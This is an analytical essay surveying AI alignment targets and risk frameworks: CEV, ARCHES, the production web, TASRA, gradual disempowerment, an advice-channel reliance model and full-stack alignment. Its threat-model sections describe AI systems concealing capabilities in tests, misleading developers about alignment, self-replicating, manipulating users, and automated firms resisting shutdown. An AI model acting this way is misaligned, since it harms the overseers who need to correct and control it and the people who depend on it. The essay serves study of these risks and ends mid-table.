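The solvent could stay in the riverbed for decades, so it may harm people who aren't born yet, as well as the fish. Suppose, as in the case where the utilitarian AI took the job, that the solvent costs present residents $3 million a year. If each year's release will also cost later residents $2 million, counting them brings the total to $5 million, and the AI refuses the job.

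CEV is based on the wishes of every living human, including small children and peoples who have never heard of AI. Yudkowsky would not have an AI extrapolate each mind in isolation, because a six-month-old's own psychology may contain nothing that leads toward becoming an adult human. CEV leaves out the dead and animals, although according to Arbital, animals would probably gain protection through people who care about them. If most people would get little out of hurting animals, even a small minority who strongly objected could prevail. Counting animals' own wishes might lock in a moral mistake, and those wishes might turn out to be very strange.

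Arbital also calls "everyone now alive" a Schelling point, meaning an option that people can settle on because it stands out. An unsigned commenter on the page disagrees, arguing that people could just as well propose including everyone who has ever lived, or weighting people by their current influence. Equal weights would also take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which seems unlikely to win their cooperation.

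The reasons for drawing the line there don't fit together very well. Arbital points out that the dead and animals can't withdraw their support, but an uncontacted tribe can't either, and Arbital includes it. One reason it gives is that the tribe's members will be present in the future, which is at least as true of the people who will live by the river in 2100.

Gabriel notes that an AI that follows living people's preferences will consider future people only as far as the living care about them, and that this concern is likely to fade the further off those future people are. He would rather start from the principle that future people matter in their own right. Principles can also cover animals and the value of the natural world, though the people choosing the principles would all be living humans.

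### Asking the public

Developers already train models on people's judgements, but LaCroix observes that the standard methods aim at average preferences and obscure real differences between people. Among the alternatives he describes, *jury learning* models several evaluators and keeps their judgements separate. The "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, approximates a democratic deliberation in which people debate and revise competing views.

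Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, one of the earlier projects that *Beyond Preferences* (2026) cites, used public input to align a language model, and OpenAI worked on collective alignment in 2025. Projects like these can consult only a tiny part of humanity; a panel of a thousand people would include about one in every eight million people alive.

A panel of a thousand is enough for some purposes. If the organisers could choose its members at random from the whole world, and half of humanity supported some principle, the panel's figure would be within about three percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. Such a panel could be quite good at finding the points of near-universal agreement that Korinek and Balwit need. But only about 40 of its members would live in the United States, so a panel of a thousand Americans would be very different. A people of eight million would have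 a 37% chance of having no member on the global panel, and the 20,000 residents by the river would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of having one.

A larger sample would improve precision. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree on something. A random survey of about 2,700 people could measure what humanity thinks now with that precision. But CEV requires knowing what the same people would think after another fifty years of growing up, which the survey couldn't measure.

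A larger sample would also not provide the legitimacy that Gabriel hopes to get from voting, since nearly everyone on Earth would still not have been asked. A panel could speak for those people if they had some say in setting it up and some way to dismiss it, as voters do with a parliament.

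## Human survival as the minimum target: the ARCHES framework

In their 2020 report ARCHES, Critch and Krueger focus on human extinction because it is relatively concrete and almost everyone wants to avoid it. They examine how each of 29 AI research directions might reduce the risk, without arguing that extinction is likely.

This standard also avoids a dispute about what alignment means. In multi/multi delegation, the ARCHES term for many people handing tasks to many AI systems, some people may get rich while others get poor, and they will disagree about whether the systems are aligned. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog post about ARCHES, quotes Critch's view that one can ask "did the AI technology lead to human extinction?" without having that debate.

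### What makes AI prepotent

Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotent AI sets two conditions for how the AI changes the Earth. The change must be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the planet so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. People must also be unable to stop or reverse it, even if they all suddenly agreed that they should. Altering the change doesn't count as stopping it, so an automated mining industry would still meet the second condition if people could move its digging from farmland to deserts but couldn't stop it.

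They describe three abilities that might make AI prepotent:

- *Technological autonomy*: the AI does research and engineering better than the world's top experts combined. It could build other prepotent systems, or expand its own industry until humans can't contend with it, much as animals can't contend with ours.
- *Replication speed*: the AI copies itself and uses up resources faster than people can respond. A virus can kill a much more intelligent animal this way, since it only has to get past the immune system.
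- *Social acumen*: the AI persuades nations to give up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger point out that one man's speeches and writings did much to bring about the Holocaust.

None of these requires a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as something that outdoes the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger avoid the term for that reason, and because they think Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable assume it behaves roughly like a rational agent. For the same reasons, they define an AI system broadly, as any collection of automated decision-making units. A thousand trading programs could be prepotent together even if each was easy to switch off and none had a plan.

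### From transformative to unsurvivable

Critch and Krueger also call misaligned prepotent AI *unsurvivable*, because deploying it would create conditions in which the human species can't survive. They accept that other work may need a stricter test of alignment. Unsurvivable AI is a subset of prepotent AI, which is a subset of *transformative AI*. That last term comes from the funder Open Philanthropy and roughly corresponds to the first condition for prepotence. Deploying each kind leaves people with fewer options.

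| What people have deployed | What they can no longer do | What they may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Avoid a huge change to the Earth | Stop or reverse the change |
| Prepotent AI | Stop or reverse the change | Steer it |
| Unsurvivable AI | Prevent human extinction | Nothing that would save the species |

A system can move down this table long after its launch, and Critch and Krueger count the move as a new deployment event. For example, a war could make unchanged software unsurvivable by destroying the resources that people needed to control it, and testing the software before its release wouldn't reveal this.

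### Why unstoppable change would probably be fatal

Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, and a narrow range of temperatures and air pressures, while machines can work under the ocean, in space, and on Mars. In their *human fragility argument*, Critch and Krueger conclude that most possible future states of the Earth would kill us, and that a prepotent AI nobody had tried to make safe would therefore probably lead to one of them. Because there are so many routes to extinction, the argument doesn't depend on any particular one being likely.

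For example, suppose that human life depends on 20 physical conditions, and that an unstoppable transformation has a 5% chance of ruining each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one condition fails is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If developers could reduce each chance to 0.1%, the total would be only about 2%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how careful people are, and Critch and Krueger leave open how much care would be enough. They cite researchers who expect accidents in any complex, tightly connected system, and others who study hazardous organisations that have run for decades without incident. They also ask why anyone would take the risk when they could build highly beneficial AI that isn't prepotent.

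Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against assuming too quickly that a disaster would lead to extinction. People live in many places and circumstances, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented global disaster. This is a good reply to scenarios that end with a financial collapse or a regional war. It is less effective against the fragility argument, which concerns unstoppable changes to the whole planet. However, anyone who makes that argument still has to explain why an AI would change the air or the water so much.

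### Five errors and four conditions

Critch and Krueger next ask how anyone could make the mistake of deploying unsurvivable AI. They sort the possibilities by asking a series of questions about the developers, so each case belongs in the first row of this table that fits it.

| Error | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated development | No single team was responsible for the technology | One group's system acquires a missing ability from another group's open-source algorithm |
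| Unrecognised prepotence | The team didn't realise that people would be unable to stop it | The system's behaviour in tests conceals what it can do |
| Unrecognised misalignment | The team knew it was prepotent but thought humans would survive | The system misleads the team about its alignment |
| Involuntary deployment | The team knew the danger, but somebody or something else released it | Hackers steal the code and run it |
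| Voluntary deployment | The team allowed it | Someone persuades the team with a confusing moral argument |

Four social conditions make these errors more likely. In an *unsafe development race*, teams take money and time away from safety to win. *Economic displacement* leaves most people with nothing to offer in trade, and so no way to bargain for humanity's preservation. *Human enfeeblement* means people become weaker in mind or body because machines do so much for them, and then mismanage the dangerous technologies they have inherited. The last condition is that people can no longer discuss the risk properly, perhaps because of false alarms, party politics, secrecy or an association with science fiction.

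Unlike the four conditions, the five errors are meant to cover every case. The first error matters most for a population of systems because it has no team whose knowledge or intentions a regulator could investigate, whereas each of the other four does.

### The production web

Andrew Critch told a story of this kind in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies begin to use software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that the managers hand most of their work over to it, and firms that refuse to use it fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, power and manufacturing can do business faster with each other than with firms run by people. Eventually they form a *production web*, a group of companies that needs no input from outside.

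At first this goes well for most people. Goods are cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. But the firms switch to digital currencies, regulators can no longer trace their transactions, and even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone is certain that something is wrong, the facilities are too well defended to close, and people depend on them. The firms go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need, until humans can no longer survive.

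The definitions in ARCHES apply to this story as follows.

1. *Is the web an AI system?* Yes, even though different companies own its parts and some of them compete.
2. *Is it transformative?* It becomes so once machines have replaced most human work, a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.
3. *Is it prepotent?* Not at the start, when the managers could still switch the software off. It becomes prepotent when even a united humanity could no longer close the firms. Nobody launches anything new that day, but Critch and Krueger would count it as a deployment event.
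4. *Is it misaligned?* Yes, from the moment when people can no longer prevent their extinction, which may be years before anyone runs short of water. If people can't steer the firms at all, this happens as soon as the web becomes prepotent.
5. *Which error was it?* Uncoordinated development, made more likely by economic displacement. ARCHES already contains a short version of the story, in which automated corporations replace human institutions and people lose their leverage in trade.

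Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In a much faster one, automated organisations build factories that each build five more factories a day. If materials never ran out, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. This version reaches prepotence through replication, while the slower versions depend more on competition.

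The ending stays the same because the process doesn't depend on who carries out each step. Critch compares it to friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. In the same way, a firm that refuses to automate loses customers to one that does. A model-centric critic might reply that each firm's software must already be misaligned, since no owner wants to suffocate. The story does describe the firms' real objectives as opaque networks learned from business practice, and Critch doesn't dismiss this explanation. He would try both to give every agent a strong preference against pushing humans aside and to reduce the competitive pressure, and thinks both are arguably necessary.

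### A process that people could stop but don't

In another version of the production web, some people ask their governments to shut the firms down. The governments do nothing, because a shutdown would mean a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them for survival. The second condition for prepotence removes much of this obstacle by assuming that all humans agree. The people who depend on the firms would then side with the governments, and only the firms' own defences would stand in the way.

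Suppose those defences are weak. The firms feed half of humanity and slowly poison the world's water. The people they feed block every attempt to close them, because closure would cause a famine among them. A united humanity could close the firms in any year, so the web isn't prepotent, and therefore isn't misaligned as ARCHES defines the word. If the poisoning becomes irreversible and fatal in year 40, the web becomes prepotent and unsurvivable at once, too late for either label to serve as a warning. If the damage remains reversible until the last people die, the web never meets either definition.

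Critch and Krueger's term *extinctive AI* seems to cover this second ending. It means AI that would lead humanity to extinction along a path where people could have saved themselves at every point but failed to. Critch and Krueger say this may be very important, but they set it aside.

The case doesn't fit easily into Critch and Krueger's classification, however. They place extinctive AI strictly between prepotent and unsurvivable AI, so extinctive AI has to be prepotent. The case fits if people can't stop the firms but could get them to spare the water. It doesn't fit if people could simply close the firms, although the description of extinctive AI applies just as well then. The easiest repair would be to let the extinctive category include AI that isn't prepotent. Critch and Krueger also call such an extinction "somehow willful", which is an odd way to describe an outcome that nobody wanted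 and that came from a failure to agree.

This kind of failure is familiar. Everyone on Earth could stop burning coal and oil tomorrow if they all agreed to, though at a terrible cost. People have sometimes reached such agreements in time. Critch and Krueger give the example of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists discovered the danger in 1973 and governments signed a treaty 14 years later, but people might not have that long to act in an automated economy.

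*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) retells the production web story with more emphasis on this problem. Near the end, humanity has to decide when and how to physically stop the firms. At best, people shut the firms down and then endure decades of hardship, possibly including famine. At worst, they end up fighting the firms or die before organising a defence. If they die while they could still have stopped the firms, the web was never prepotent, so the main category in ARCHES does not cover an outcome that Critch himself worries about.

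### Who brought it about

To count as unsurvivable, a system must "bring about" fatal conditions, a phrase Critch and Krueger deliberately leave undefined. In a footnote, they ask whether system A has brought about a disaster if it built system B, which then caused the disaster. They add that nobody can make a scientific claim that a system won't bring about such conditions without first defining the phrase.

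In the production web, for example, suppose a thousand firms each use a thousandth of the world's fresh water, and people would die even if any one of them stopped. If "bring about" means that the disaster wouldn't have happened without the firm, no single firm has brought it about, but the thousand together have. Treating the whole web as one AI system solves that problem, but the web plus somebody's phone assistant is also a collection of decision-making units whose deployment ends in extinction, even though the assistant contributed nothing to it. A regulator would still need a way to decide which parts to change.

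Critch and Russell focus on accountability, sorting large-scale harms from AI into six types according to who created the technology and what its creators expected or intended.

| Type | Who is accountable, and what they expected |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is primarily accountable |
| Bigger than expected | The creators didn't expect a major effect on society |
| Worse than expected | They expected a major effect but no substantial risk |
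| Wilful indifference | They expected harm as a side effect and went ahead |
| Criminal weaponisation | They intended harm and weren't acting mainly for a state |
| State weaponisation | They intended harm and were acting for a state |

The production web belongs to the first type, and so does a real event, the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage. An invented example of the third type is an email assistant that learns from which of its suggestions people send. Nervous users send more of them, so the assistant gradually makes a large part of the population afraid of offending each other.

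These types cover much more than extinction, and a case doesn't have to involve prepotent AI. But they classify harms by how they came about, so a market crash and human extinction can belong to the same type. Critch and Russell acknowledge that covering every case doesn't make a classification useful, since sorting disasters by whether they fall on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case too. Theirs is useful mainly because it draws attention to harms for which no single company is responsible. To address such harms, they want an institution that monitors algorithms worldwide and regularly assesses whether humanity can still shut down or redirect the automated economy. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published classifications of AI risk, includes *TASRA*.

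### Survival as the threshold

Survival has wide support as a goal, even among people who disagree about almost everything else in AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people in 2023, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Survival is also easier to judge than whether AI has benefited everyone, which would require deciding what counts as a benefit to people who want different things.

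Some cases are still unclear. For example, if everyone replaced themselves with a digital copy of their own mind, people would disagree about whether humanity had died out. Critch and Krueger leave this question open because they suspect the answer makes little difference to most current research.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that the focus on extinction may keep society from dealing with the dangers AI poses today. Critch is sympathetic to work on those dangers. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he said that people who get angry with researchers for studying unfair loans instead of extinction are slowing down their own cause, because both groups need computer scientists to talk openly about what could go wrong. His response addresses attitudes between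 the two groups, but a laboratory with only one grant still has to choose which kind of work to fund.

The more serious limitation is that people can survive without having any power. A prepotent AI could keep eight billion people fed, healthy and entertained forever, and never let them decide anything important. It wouldn't be misaligned by the standard in ARCHES, because humans survive. Bostrom would count some futures like this as existential catastrophes, and Sienicki and Sienicki list permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome that could occur even if people stayed alive and prosperous. Critch and Krueger leave such futures out to avoid a debate about which ones are bad enough to include. They would still object to building this AI because it is prepotent, since they regard losing control of the future as a highly objectionable risk.

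Even that objection fails if people gradually lose their influence to AI systems but could regain it by unanimous agreement. The systems wouldn't be prepotent and nobody would have died, so neither ARCHES test would detect a problem.

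## Keeping human influence over the economy, culture and the state

People could lose their influence over the world as AI replaces them step by step, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment* in their January 2025 paper of the same name. They study it in the economy, culture and the state. These are *societal systems*, meaning large structures that people both shape and depend on.

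They call these systems aligned to the extent that the systems satisfy what humans want, but they don't claim that any system satisfies everyone, and they decline to argue about whether existing systems are ethical or just. A market can give its customers what they want and still be abhorrent. Human demand sustains human trafficking, for example. The argument requires only that today's systems satisfy people to some extent, and that AI could remove what makes the systems do so.

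### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their case in this order:

1. Societal systems now produce much of what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep them that way. *Explicit alignment* comes from deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. *Implicit alignment* comes from the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of alignment weaken.
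4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all become misaligned together, people will probably end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

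The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Someone who boycotts a coffee company for mistreating its farmers is using explicit alignment. But the company also needs farmers, drivers and baristas, and has to pay them enough to turn up. These workers spend their wages on what they want, which gives other companies a reason to make it. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the influence that comes from being needed as workers because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

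This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and even if every café owner who buys a coffee machine gets exactly the machine she asked for.

### Wages, ideas and taxes

In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Suppose a smaller economy produces $100 billion a year, of which workers earn $60 billion. AI then raises output to $1,000 billion and wages to $90 billion. Workers earn 50% more, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 9%, and companies have much less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*.

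*Absolute disempowerment* means that people struggle to meet even basic needs. If workers used to spend $30 billion on food and housing, and demand from data centres raised land and energy prices until the same food and housing cost $100 billion, the workers' higher wages would no longer cover them.

A café owner who keeps her baristas may lose customers to a cheaper automated café, as in Critch's production web. Expectations of automation add to the pressure. A student has little reason to spend six years training for a job that AI may be doing when she graduates, and the resulting shortage of trained people gives employers another reason to automate.

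Culture changes through selection, as people adopt some ideas and customs and pass them on. Some of these spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. Until now the damage has been limited because a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems can create an idea, refine it and pass it to other AI systems, the idea could survive without human followers. AI could also test new variants much faster than societies learn to resist the harmful ones.

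Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and people did much of the spreading, so the case only partly supports the argument.

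In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) considers culture the most dangerous of the three systems because it shapes what people want, so they may not experience a cultural loss as a loss. This is plausible but hard to test. If people say they are happy with a culture made mostly by AI, their answer fits equally well whether or not they have lost something.

The state's dependence on its citizens is easier to observe. Governments need taxes, soldiers and officials, and the historian Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed them to become more responsive. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might not. On taxes, Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Their rulers need citizens' work less and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

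Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, make the same comparison. They also take a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can collect by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε describes how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. With ε at 0.5, the maximum across all tax rates is about 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, but below 10% when capital receives 90%.

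Irwin and colleagues are less reliable on the rentier states. They say most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia. Saudi citizens are fairly well off by world standards but can't vote out their government, so they are a better example of relative than of absolute disempowerment. Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it also still taxes its citizens' labor.

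### How fixing one system can burden another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let the three systems correct each other, as when a government regulates a market, can also carry harmful influence. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to sway both governments and public attitudes to smoking. An AI company could likewise spend its profits on lobbying for fewer rules, and earn more as a result. Each system also faces its own pressure to adopt AI, so none may be left healthy enough to correct the others.

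Even a successful attempt to protect human influence in one area can weaken it in another. Suppose an automated café replaces a barista, and the government taxes AI companies to pay her an income. This solves her economic problem, but she now depends on the government's payments, and it no longer depends on her taxes, so she has less influence over the government and it has more over her. If the government also regulates AI-made culture to protect her, it gains power over what she reads and hears. Giving voters more direct control of the government would help, but then a harmful shift in culture would affect the law more quickly.

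The *token tax* that Irwin and colleagues propose runs into this problem. It is a surcharge on the units of data that AI models process for final customers. At a rate of 10%, the government would collect ten cents on each dollar of use. Each government would tax the use in its own country, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. A government would still have some reason to keep its citizens able to afford AI services. But if most of them lived on government payments, most of the revenue would be money the government had paid them.

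Mutual reinforcement could also preserve human influence. People start out with nearly all the money, votes and cultural reach, and they could use their strength in one system to protect their position in another. The argument shows that a decline could reinforce itself once it had begun, but not that it will begin.

Kulveit and colleagues use the two degrees of disempowerment for all three systems.

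| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People get richer but direct a shrinking share of resources | People can't afford necessities |
| Culture | Human culture thrives on the margins | People can't follow the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but votes change little | The state treats people as a threat or a nuisance |

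For culture, they compare the relative case to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Artists from these peoples have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

They suggest four kinds of response: measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and aligning the system as a whole. One limit might be a ban on AI systems owning assets. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because a country or company that gives up more of AI's benefits has a stronger incentive to cheat and is more likely to fall behind. To strengthen human influence, they suggest faster democratic processes and AI delegates that argue for people's interests.

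The last response *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes is research into *ecosystem alignment*, or how to "maintain human values and agency within complex socio-technical systems". This research would draw on fields such as ecology and institutional economics. The paper also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so ecosystem alignment is more a research question than a solution.

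### Would aligned AI solve the problem?

The most detailed criticism is in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The critic asks how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies could lose power if their AI systems were truthful and did what these leaders wanted. The critic argues that the leaders would get a warning and are few enough to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

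In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant says that *corrigibility*, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, would solve the problem. Another thinks technical solutions are necessary but that nobody would know what to do next if they worked.

Much depends on whom the AI is aligned with. A tax office's AI might serve the office's goals, which may differ from what taxpayers or even the minister in charge want. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say in what it does. If the AI obeyed the minister personally, she would gain far more power than ministers have now, which is the concentration of power that the critic fears. The comparison with the King is imperfect, though, because English kings didn't lose their power unnoticed. Parliament fought a civil war against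 Charles I and executed him.

A truthful adviser also has to stay one. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a formal model to study an AI that can only talk. Let *r* be the share of a person's behaviour that follows its advice. After each round, *r* becomes

(1 − δ)*r* + η(1 − *r*),

where η is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If *r* starts at zero, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.02, reliance reaches 60% after ten rounds. If the adviser then stops encouraging it, it takes another 34 rounds to fall by half.

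Oberman measures a person's power by what they could still secure if an adviser's messages were as unhelpful as possible. He proves that relying more on the adviser never increases this power if the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone. An adviser rewarded for approval will build reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one example, it never does so in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen, so a test using short sessions would miss the problem. Capping the adviser's influence from outside limits the loss of power, and clearing its memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, but neither undoes harm already done.

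The model supports the critic as well as Kulveit and colleagues, because an adviser that seeks approval is arguably misaligned. It also leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, which is a large part of the purpose of good advice.

### Owning the machines

The critic points out that, if AI systems earn no wages, the other $910 billion in the example economy goes to the owners of companies and land, who are people. AI could invest the money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. Competition also doesn't require anyone to let AI systems own property, since an owner can compete just as well by telling the systems to make as much money as possible for her.

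Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge (2025) that ownership doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs were human too, so this example shows that particular owners can lose power, not that people as a whole will.

A better reply is that property is only as secure as the state's enforcement of it. A worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on shares has no other income if she loses them. She therefore depends more on the courts and the government, at a time when the government depends less on her.

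The critic accepts that only a small fraction of people own enough capital to benefit much, and that automation could concentrate power without anyone trying to seize it. These are large concessions if the goal is for individuals to keep influence too, because the critic's argument then supports only the claim that humanity collectively keeps its share, not that someone such as a barista does.

The critic also tries to construct a convincing case in which even the owners lose. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds more that adapt their models. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People come to believe that AI systems deserve to pursue their own goals, and the few who object use AI less and so become poorer relative to everyone else. This scenario requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. The critic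 doubts that this situation would last, because people would have millions of AI systems working on alignment.

### The record of past automation

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from the machines that took over weaving, washing and arithmetic, because those machines did only narrow tasks. People found other work when those machines arrived. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do, but AI can increasingly work that out as well as do the sum. Workers can move to new jobs only while there are jobs that people do better or more cheaply than AI.

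History isn't entirely comforting either. Irwin and colleagues describe *Engels' Pause*, from about 1790 to 1830, when British output per worker rose quickly but real wages stagnated. Wages eventually recovered, but factories still needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by Korinek and Suh's work, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, we could infer little about later wages from rising wages in the next few years.

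Evidence of displacement is limited so far. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, which found that in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment had fallen for early-career workers but not for experienced ones.

### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios treat people as passive, although workers have resisted new technology before. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in the European Union, China and the United States because their institutions differ, and he thinks Kulveit and colleagues wrongly assume a fairly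 uniform global process. In his view, people's expectations about AI could cause a major upheaval before the technology does.

Jedlička is right that the paper says little about how people would organise. But it discusses strikes, boycotts and revolutions, and gives reasons to expect each to become less effective. An employer with AI workers can ignore a strike, and a government with enough surveillance may stop a protest before it starts. His own examples are mixed, since he concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

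*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that much of the work on this risk can wait, because people will have time to understand a slow process and can use AI to help them respond. This would be good advice if people's bargaining power stayed the same. But a strike works best while the employer still needs the strikers, and people who waited for clear evidence might likewise have less power to act on it.

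### Is influence worth keeping?

The critic's last objection is that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good. People are often selfish and incompetent, and letting them run society when better decision-makers are available might be like letting a ten-year-old make its big decisions. Human influence can also do harm. Kulveit and colleagues themselves mention popular movements that promoted discrimination, and they aren't sure that direct democracy would satisfy people's preferences better in the long run.

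This exposes a gap in their position. They define alignment as satisfying what people want but disempowerment as losing influence, and a benevolent AI government might satisfy everyone without letting anyone influence it. Bales (2024) uses the term *disenfranchisement* for AI systems playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists it beside his two other kinds of disempowerment: *domination*, in which AI systems exercise power over people, and *incapacitation*, in which they undermine people's ability to get what they want. A government that satisfied everyone in this way might avoid incapacitation but would still involve disenfranchisement.

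There are two ways to defend influence in such a case. One is that people need it as insurance, because a government that satisfies them today may not in fifty years. The other is that depending on someone else's goodwill is bad even if the goodwill lasts. Oberman's measure of power reflects this second idea, which he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone who rejects it could still accept the first.

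Insurance doesn't require people to make every decision themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules. They count disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. They add that deciding which forms of influence matter is a value judgement.

People may need practice to keep their means of influence. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues for reserving some important decisions for human deliberation, even if it is slower, because institutions lose the ability to deliberate when they don't use it. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and in 25 to 35 years with some standard ones. These figures depend on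 the simulation's assumptions and shouldn't be treated as forecasts.

For example, a city council could let AI write its bus timetables for years while keeping the legal right to overrule them. If nobody at the council could write a timetable any more, and every outside expert relied on the same AI, that right would give the council very little control.

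## Aligning AI systems and institutions together

Kulveit and colleagues posed ecosystem alignment as a research question but did not say how to achieve it. Two other proposals are more specific. *Full-stack alignment* would give AI systems and institutions a better shared record of what people value. *Institutional AI* would use monitoring and penalties to make following the rules the better option for AI agents.

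### How a value gets lost on the way up

Edelman and colleagues define full-stack alignment as aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value at the same time. In computing, a "stack" is a set of layers built on top of each other. Here the layers are the user, the AI system, the company, the market and the government. The recommender that polarised its users did what its company wanted and still harmed people. More capable AI won't remove the problem. For example, a trading bot could obey the letter of every financial regulation while exploiting the gaps between them.

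A social network translates a user's wish for meaningful connection into engagement for the recommender, daily active users for the managers and quarterly revenue for the investors. Suppose a woman arranges dinner with an old friend one evening and logs off, then scrolls alone until midnight the next. The second evening probably earned the company more, and revenue doesn't show that it gave her less of the connection she wanted.

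Edelman and colleagues give two other reasons why such problems last. People may share a goal that their institutions give them no way to express. Parents and voters might want schools to produce creative, well-rounded citizens, but if schools publish only test scores, the debate will be about test scores. Correction is also slow, since a law can take years to pass, while a company can change its software in a week.

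### Three ways to record a value

Edelman and colleagues blame much of this on how institutions and AI developers represent values. They want a representation that is *robust*, so that nobody mistakes an addiction or a fad for a value. It should also cover *collective values*, such as trust within a community, and *generalise*, giving guidance in situations nobody foresaw when recording the values.

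Economists and AI developers often describe what people want as preferences, which rank options without the reasons behind the ranking. Someone who puts her career before her family has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or afraid of her boss. When two groups disagree about free speech, their rankings make the disagreement look like a difference in taste, although each group could offer reasons that might change the other's mind.

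Developers also write values into prompts and lists of principles. Text is flexible, and language models interpret it fairly well, but it can be ambiguous. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI system told to be helpful could give them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. If the developers later add "be safe", they can't easily predict how the two instructions will interact. The slogans people contribute can be ambiguous too. "Abolish the Police" may express a considered view about public safety or just loyalty to a political side.

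*Thick models of value* restrict what can count as a value. Philosophers call a word like "cruel" thick because it both describes and condemns an act, whereas "bad" only condemns it. Edelman and colleagues compare their models to a grammar, which limits how people build sentences but not what they say. A model might require a value to be part of living well, which would exclude acquiring wealth, since wealth is only a means. It might also count something as a norm only if a real community accepts it. A model could also record how one value improves on others. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact may decide that respect for the listener is what matters, and use that to judge when to be blunt.

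| Requirement | Preferences | Values as text | Thick models |
|---|---|---|---|
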